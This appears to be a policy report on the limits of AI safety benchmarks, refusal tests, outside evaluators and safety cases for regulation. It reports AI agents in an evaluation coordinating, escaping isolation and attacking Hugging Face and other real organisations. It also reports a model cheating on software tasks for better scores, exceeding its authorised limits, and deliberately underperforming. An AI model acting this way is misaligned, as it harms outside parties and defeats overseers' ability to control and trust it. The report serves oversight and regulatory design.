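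OpenAI's claim that it could safely release a model like Astra needs stronger evidence. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got past the model's refusals fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight different jailbreaks would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once.

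That calculation covers only the model. OpenAI also uses programs called classifiers to detect misuse, and looks for abuse after it has happened. The model may therefore answer a request without the answer reaching the user. The 91.5% is evidence that one layer of protection improved, but the case for release depends on how all the layers work together.

Outsiders would find it hard to verify either decision. Someone with ordinary access cannot measure the model's full hacking ability, because the safeguards are meant to keep users from reaching it. Testers need a version with fewer restrictions. xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and reports that they confirmed its internal findings on hacking ability. This is better than no check, but the public still learns the evaluators' conclusion from xAI.

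### One withheld model and one split result

In late September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. These tests measured propensity, or what a model tends to do, whereas the Critical designation was about capability. A few clear failures in such tests can be reason enough not to release a product.

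A few weeks earlier, on 9 September, OpenAI had added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI told readers to also consider the remaining failures, signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model that passes a test resembling its training may have learned only how to behave in that kind of situation.

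In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. It is easier to support the claim that a model has reached a threshold, because testers can show what it did, and a mistake would usually lead to unnecessary safeguards. To show that it has not reached the next one, a developer has to show that its testers would have found the more dangerous ability if the model had it.

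A low benchmark score is not enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability unless the testers also show how hard they tried to bring out that ability. Rerunning a public biology benchmark on the released product would not show whether the model has the ability, since safeguards may block the relevant answers.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

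Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Neither company had meant its tests to reach outside systems.

Earlier tests had given some warning of the incidents. CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws. xAI quotes scores from other developers' system cards of 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both measured without safeguards. These may not be the models that caused the incidents, but the scores show that both companies had models with considerable hacking ability.

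In June, METR had also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks, which was evidence that OpenAI's models broke rules to get better scores. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently had a similar aim, but pursued it outside the test environment.

Refusal tests would not have helped much here. They measure how a model responds when a user asks for something prohibited, but the users in these evaluations were the developers' own testers, who had given the agents legitimate hacking tasks. The developers needed to test whether an agent would stay within its assigned targets when it could get a better result by leaving them. Such a test needs tempting ways out of the environment, and the environment itself has to be properly sealed, which a high hacking score cannot establish.

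The incidents also happened during testing, while many of the rules in safety frameworks concern release, so a developer can cause harm before release and still pass every release test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

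The earlier benchmarks correctly indicated that the models could hack and would sometimes cheat. They did not measure whether the agents were under control, so it would have been a mistake to treat good refusal rates as evidence of control.

### What benchmark developers say

Published documents show which results a company chose to report, but not how much those results influenced its decisions. Interviews can help show this. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four working in industry and one in academia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each.

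The interviewees thought safety benchmarks should help measure progress, compare models and hold developers accountable. One suggested that governments could use them to put regulations into practice. But the interviewees from industry described evaluating real products with internal tests, red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and did not use published benchmarks for this work.

Part of the reason is that a deployed product keeps changing. One interviewee described internal evaluation as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts". If users find a new way to get harmful advice from a chatbot, the company can see it in the logs and add it to the next round of tests. The makers of a public benchmark usually cannot see those logs. Only one of the five makers had regularly updated a benchmark after publication, and the other four had no plans to. One had intended to but lost the incentive because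 he did not know whether anyone was using it.

The person who updated his benchmark estimated an expiry date for each dataset. He believed that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, because developers will soon collect it as training data. This is probably too pessimistic about some tests, since a model can still fail on prompts that have been public for years. But his concern explains why a company would prefer private tests for its own decisions.

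The interviewees also disagreed about what to do when people grade the same reply differently. One had organised several rounds of training and discussion for mental health experts, who still struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and he treated the disagreement as a problem to solve. Another thought it reflected real differences between cultures, and that a benchmark should include a wider range of views. Such disagreement matters for compliance because a pass mark needs a single decision about which replies count as failures. If experts disagree about 10% of the replies, a difference of two percentage points between companies may depend mostly on whose opinion the benchmark adopted.

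Two interviewees doubted that published scores mean much. One said that a bad score has no clear consequences, and that a good one mainly lets a company say "oh, my product is okay". He saw many benchmarks as part of public relations. The other worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

Li and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study, *More than Marketing?* (2025), in which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. According to Li and colleagues' summary, participants generally knew the weaknesses of benchmarks and often considered them insufficient for making decisions. Participants often built internal tools they found more relevant, but companies rarely shared these tools or let outsiders examine them.

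One study looked at people who build benchmarks and the other at people who might use them, and both found a similar preference for internal tests. This makes the finding more believable than either study would alone, but neither can show how common the preference is. Even if Li and colleagues had chosen their four industry participants at random and all four had rejected published benchmarks, the result would be compatible with as few as about 47% of practitioners doing the same. They actually found participants through their own contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about benchmarks may have been more likely to take part.

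The interviewees' areas of work also limit the conclusion. They had worked on mental health, bias, toxicity, well-being, differences in values and evaluation methods. None was described as a specialist in hacking or biological weapons, so the interviews provide little evidence about the tests behind decisions like the one on Astra. Company records also show that xAI, in a clear exception to the general pattern, used the published benchmark MASK as a condition for release, though it then released a model that failed to meet the condition.

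These interviews give plausible reasons why a company might publish one set of scores and base its decisions on another, but there are too few of them to show how often this happens. Internal tests that draw on user logs are probably a better guide to how a product behaves, though outsiders cannot rerun them. A regulator who accepts only public benchmarks may therefore miss the evidence the company relies on, but accepting internal results requires trusting the company or getting access to its data.

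## Ways regulators and developers could use benchmark results

Most proposals for using benchmarks better would change which models are tested, who holds the test questions, what developers must report, or what other evidence must accompany the score.

### Cheap screening, then targeted tests

In his study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would take a low-cost screen that combines several capability benchmarks with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control, such as conversations with simulated users. A model that stayed below a capability threshold and raised no red flags would generally need no further safety tests. A model above the threshold would go on to tests of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model intended for a high-risk use, such as medical diagnosis, would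 also take these further tests, however limited its abilities.

The main benefit is lower cost. Suppose the screen costs €5,000 per model and the full set of tests €100,000. Fully testing 200 models would cost €20 million. If only 20 of them needed the full set, screening all 200 and fully testing those 20 would cost €3 million.

A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold, decide what counts as a red flag and replace outdated tests. Vanschoren refers to a recommendation that authorities update capability benchmarks every six months, and thinks it should probably cover safety benchmarks too. Regular updates would help with the many benchmarks that nobody maintains. They would also create a legal problem, because a model could pass a test in May and fail the revised version in July. The rules would have to state which version applies and how long a result remains valid.

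Vanschoren would also let regulators classify a model as carrying systemic risk based on "a combination of" high capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. It is unclear from this wording whether either alone would be enough. But he argues that a model much less capable than frontier models can still be dangerous, which suggests that harmful tendencies should count even without high capability.

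The tiers could undermine that idea. A weak model that readily helps with cyberattacks would fall below the capability threshold, and the screen checks only for manipulation and loss of control. Nobody would run the test that reveals the problem. Regulators could fix this by adding a few harmful requests about each of the other dangers to the screen. If a model helped with 10% of requests about cyberattacks, 30 independent prompts would catch at least one failure about 96% of the time.

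The screen rewards developers for low capability scores, as the AI Act's current classification does. Vanschoren calls for measures against deliberate underperformance but does not design any. Since the screen is meant to be cheap, regulators could run it themselves.

### Hidden questions held by an independent body

If an independent body keeps the test questions secret, developers cannot train their models on them. MLCommons does this with AILuminate's official prompts, and governments have begun building their own hidden tests.

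In July 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that developers cannot see. Researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can volunteer their models to see how they compare with competitors' models. According to PYMNTS, the first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety video, so the programme does not yet test how models respond to harmful requests. NIST warns that results from a few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing a result does not mean the government endorses the product.

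DualChem, released in October 2026, is closer to a safety benchmark. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with NIST's AI centre, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Each of its 600 chemistry questions could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around half of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it.

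That finding doesn't show that the models broke a rule. A usage policy might allow an answer about a common laboratory process even if the process could also help someone make a weapon. Hiding the questions makes the scores more trustworthy, but someone still has to decide which answers the policy prohibits.

Hidden questions can also leak. If the testing body sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The body would have to run the model on its own computers or get an enforceable promise that the developer will delete the records. It should also limit how often a developer can retake the test. Outsiders still couldn't check the questions for mistakes, although the body could publish each set once it stops using it.

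### What developers should report with a score

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), summarised in the policy brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?*, sets out 46 quality criteria drawn from earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and other specialists. The criteria include whether experts helped design the benchmark, whether its code is public, whether its makers explain how to interpret the scores and whether users can report faults.

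The researchers used these criteria to assess 24 benchmarks, giving up to 15 points for each criterion. Benchmarks for general-purpose models averaged 10.6 for design but only 5.5 for implementation, which includes whether other people can run the test. MMLU, the widely used multiple-choice exam, had the lowest usability score of the 24. Most of the benchmarks gave users no good way to tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

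Many of these faults are easy to fix. A benchmark's makers can add instructions for running the code, or a contact address, in an afternoon. A regulator could therefore refuse to consider scores from benchmarks that lack such basics. But the criteria measure general quality, so even a benchmark that met all 46 might not test what a particular law requires.

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices and focuses on the people who run the tests. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, but does not appear to have issued a final version. In July, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) still linked to the draft.

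Smith (2026) summarises the main advice in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should record whether a benchmark measures that directly or only something related, report the uncertainty in the score, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. They should also think carefully before giving a model internet access, because the model could look up the answers.

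For the hypothetical weapons test in the opening section, a developer following this advice would report the 99% refusal rate with a 95% confidence interval of about 97.7% to 99.6%. The developer would also limit the claim to direct English requests to one version of the model.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to call on evaluators to run each task several times, report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and release transcripts so that others can see what the model did. The researchers tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen steadily.

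Repeated runs can distinguish between two models with the same refusal rate. Suppose each model answers 15 of 300 harmful requests in a single run. One always answers the same 15, while the other has a 5% chance of answering any request each time. Over five runs, the first model would answer the same 15 requests, but the second would answer about 68 different requests at least once. A developer could fix the first model by finding what the 15 requests have in common. With the second, a user who repeated any request 14 times would have about an even chance of getting an answer.

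Reporting rules make weak tests and exaggerated claims easier to spot, but they don't improve the tests. A developer could follow every reporting rule and still report results that have little to do with the law or policy they are meant to address.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model may fail to explain how to make a chemical weapon because its safeguards work or because it knows little chemistry. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should test and report both what a model can do without its safeguards and how often it helps with dangerous requests when the safeguards are on.

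They illustrated the idea with four models that newer ones have since replaced. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
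|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Either column alone would be misleading. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o helped with far more dangerous requests. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both refused most dangerous requests, but if an attacker defeated their safeguards, o1 would probably be more useful. Bowen and colleagues set cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for helping with dangerous requests, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They call these cut-offs arbitrary, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't show that OpenAI broke a rule.

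Reporting both results would help regulators judge how much a developer depends on its safeguards. It would also prevent a weak model's low harm rate from being mistaken for evidence that its safeguards work. But a high score on chemistry questions does not show that the model could guide someone through making a weapon. Safeguards that resist today's attacks may also fail against new ones.

Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to test models without safeguards. This already happens in the United States. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), CAISI, a centre within NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements with the three companies also allow testing in classified settings, which protects dangerous details but prevents the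 public from checking the results.

### Independent evaluators

A developer that tests its own model can choose favourable settings or leave out bad results. An outside evaluator can prevent this if it has enough access and does not depend too heavily on the developer.

Companies can now buy several kinds of assessment. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies products, announced three schemes on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each one covers:

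- **High-risk biometric systems.** BSI reviews a developer's technical documents and quality management against the EU AI Act. It is not yet a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to certify products, so for now the service only helps companies prepare.
- **Applications built on language models.** BSI tests the finished product for qualities such as factual accuracy and toxicity, then reports its strengths and weaknesses.
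- **Risk management.** BSI examines how a company identifies and controls a product's risks. Successful companies receive a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust, but this does not replace an assessment that the law requires.

Testing the finished product covers the company's own instructions, data and filters, but the measures Biometric Update lists for this scheme do not include resistance to jailbreaks or refusal to help with weapons. A customer who sees that BSI has assessed a chatbot should ask what BSI assessed and against which requirements.

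Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, could see far more. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind in mid-September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Anthropic's partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access similar to employees', so they may be able to examine unreleased models and results Anthropic leaves out of its system cards. If they can also monitor tests as they run, they might notice an agent leaving its test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face attack.

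However, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to use its AI tools, so Accenture has a commercial interest in the success of the products it will evaluate. According to NPR, the companies did not address this conflict in their press releases.

External evaluators have also described having too little time. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped develop xAI's refusal test, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got only four, and it reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If SecureBio had missed a dangerous ability, the short deadline could have been the reason. An employee of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

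METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at these companies. METR says that it otherwise takes no payment from the companies and controls its own research methods. These disclosures let readers consider possible bias but do not remove it. The field is small, and people with the necessary expertise have often worked with the companies they assess.

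Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A law could also let the regulator choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the developer, which would give the evaluator less reason to please the company. A minimum evaluation period would prevent the time for testing from being cut short before a release.

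Even an evaluator with full access and no conflicts of interest would be limited by the tests themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that results are very hard to generalize beyond the test setting. He still considers some findings meaningful, including fairly strong evidence that current models that cheat on tasks don't do so to pursue longer-term goals.

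### A benchmark result inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each one. A reviewer then looks for missing evidence and for facts that would prove a claim wrong. A benchmark result may support one of the smaller claims without having to prove the main claim by itself.

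The weapons clause in the opening section reads, "The assistant must not give instructions for building weapons." No test can prove that the assistant will never do this, and the invented benchmark already found five failures. In an honest safety case, the developer would therefore argue that it has fixed the known faults, that further failures are rare, and that it can catch and correct them. A regulator would have to decide whether this satisfies an absolute prohibition.

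| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and the regulator agree on what the clause prohibits | A written definition with examples, including pathogens, malicious software and school chemistry | Experts disagree about many of the replies |
| The model refuses direct requests | The 500-prompt benchmark, a human review of its five failures, and a new hidden set after the repair | Similar failures on the new set |
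| The safeguards resist people who try to defeat them | Red-teaming in several languages and over long conversations, by a team that has broken weaker safeguards | A jailbreak that works repeatedly |
| Any help that gets through is of limited use | Tests without safeguards, and studies of whether the model helps people complete dangerous tasks | Signs that testers did not bring out the model's full abilities |
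| The public product behaves like the one tested | Tests through the public app, a record of changes, and new tests after updates | An update that changes a filter or adds a tool |
| The developer finds and corrects remaining failures | Monitoring records, user reports and the time taken to fix each fault | Serious failures that outsiders find first |

In a safety case, developers also have to explain how the safeguards work together. Suppose jailbreaks get past the model's refusals 10% of the time, and a separate filter blocks 95% of harmful replies. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attempts will succeed. But an attacker who asks for the answer in code may get past both. If the filter catches only half of the replies that get past the model in this way, 5% of attempts will succeed. Developers should state which of these assumptions they are making and support it with tests of the whole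 product.

NIST has begun writing guidance on some of the evidence a safety case needs. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment from several kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI means super intelligence, introduces a draft, open for comment until 22 February, on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

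*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, argues against combining different kinds of evidence into one safety score. It recommends reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures separately. If these were averaged, a high score for documentation could offset a low score for a model that gives bomb-making instructions. A safety case can keep the three kinds of evidence separate while explaining how they bear on the same claim.

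The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. A company can choose convenient assumptions and present them in a long, persuasive document. Reviewers need the expertise to challenge the argument, the access to run their own tests and the authority to reject the safety case. Without all three, a safety case could be harder to dispute than a simple pass mark on a benchmark.

### Cost and small developers

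Checking a benchmark's results usually costs much more than running it. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies. A person who spends two minutes reading each one needs about 100 hours to check one version of the model on one type of request. NAAIMES considers it an open question whether lower-compute versions of tests are good practice.

These costs affect small companies most. A €100,000 assessment would cost a company with €2 million in annual revenue 5% of that revenue, compared with 0.01% for a company with €1 billion. Vanschoren warns that classifying too many models as carrying systemic risk could hold back smaller developers, and recommends shared testing facilities and free, open-source benchmarks. Shared facilities could also provide the hidden test sets, so companies wouldn't each have to pay for their own.

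It would be better to base the amount of testing on a model's abilities and intended use, and to subsidise tests for developers who cannot afford them. Exempting small companies altogether would be simpler but riskier, since a small team can release a model that helps with cyberattacks. Small companies that build products on someone else's model could reuse its developer's results, but would still need to test any filters, data or tools they add.

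### When the pass mark becomes the target

Ulurmak and Kurban connect many problems with benchmarks to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a regulator requires models to refuse 95% of harmful requests, developers have a reason to train for the test. The score may rise because the model has become safer, or because it has learned to recognise requests that look like those in the test.

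A model can also pass by luck. A developer can improve its odds by repeating the test, as in the earlier example, or by testing several versions of the model once each. If ten versions each refused 93% of harmful requests, and each was tested on a different set of 300 prompts, at least one would score 95% or higher about two-thirds of the time. The developer could release that version, although it would be no safer than the others.

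Regulators can make benchmarks harder to game by requiring developers to register each attempt in advance and report all of the results. They can also publish the rule, the scoring criteria and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. After release, they can compare the score with failures in ordinary use. If a model passes easily but users keep finding the same kind of failure, the test needs to change.

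Keeping the pass mark secret as well would make it harder to aim for, but developers could not know in advance whether they met the rule, and a regulator could treat companies differently without anyone noticing. A published pass mark is fairer, provided developers must also present other evidence.

### Matching the evidence to the use

A buyer can often use a benchmark with less supporting evidence than a regulator needs, because the buyer can also try the product on its own work. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership between NIST and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the US government's purchasing. NIST's AI centre will help choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. A draft contract clause would also give the government the right to evaluate products for bias, truthfulness and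 safety. The right to retest would be especially useful because suppliers often update a model after the sale.

The table sets out what a benchmark can contribute to five uses and what else each one needs.

| Use | What a benchmark can contribute | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Identifies models that need closer examination | Evidence that testers brought out the model's abilities, and a check for harmful tendencies in weaker models |
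| Regression testing | Shows whether failures became more common after an update | Enough prompts to detect the change, the same grader and settings, and some new prompts to check for memorisation |
| Procurement | Compares products on the same tasks | Trials in the buyer's own work, margins of error, and new tests after updates |
| Proof of violation | Finds replies that may break a rule | A human check of the reply and a repeat on the public product; if the rule allows some failures, enough representative prompts to show that the rate is too high |
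| Proof of compliance | Supports one part of a safety case | An agreed interpretation of the rule, red-teaming, tests with and without safeguards, monitoring after release, and independent review |
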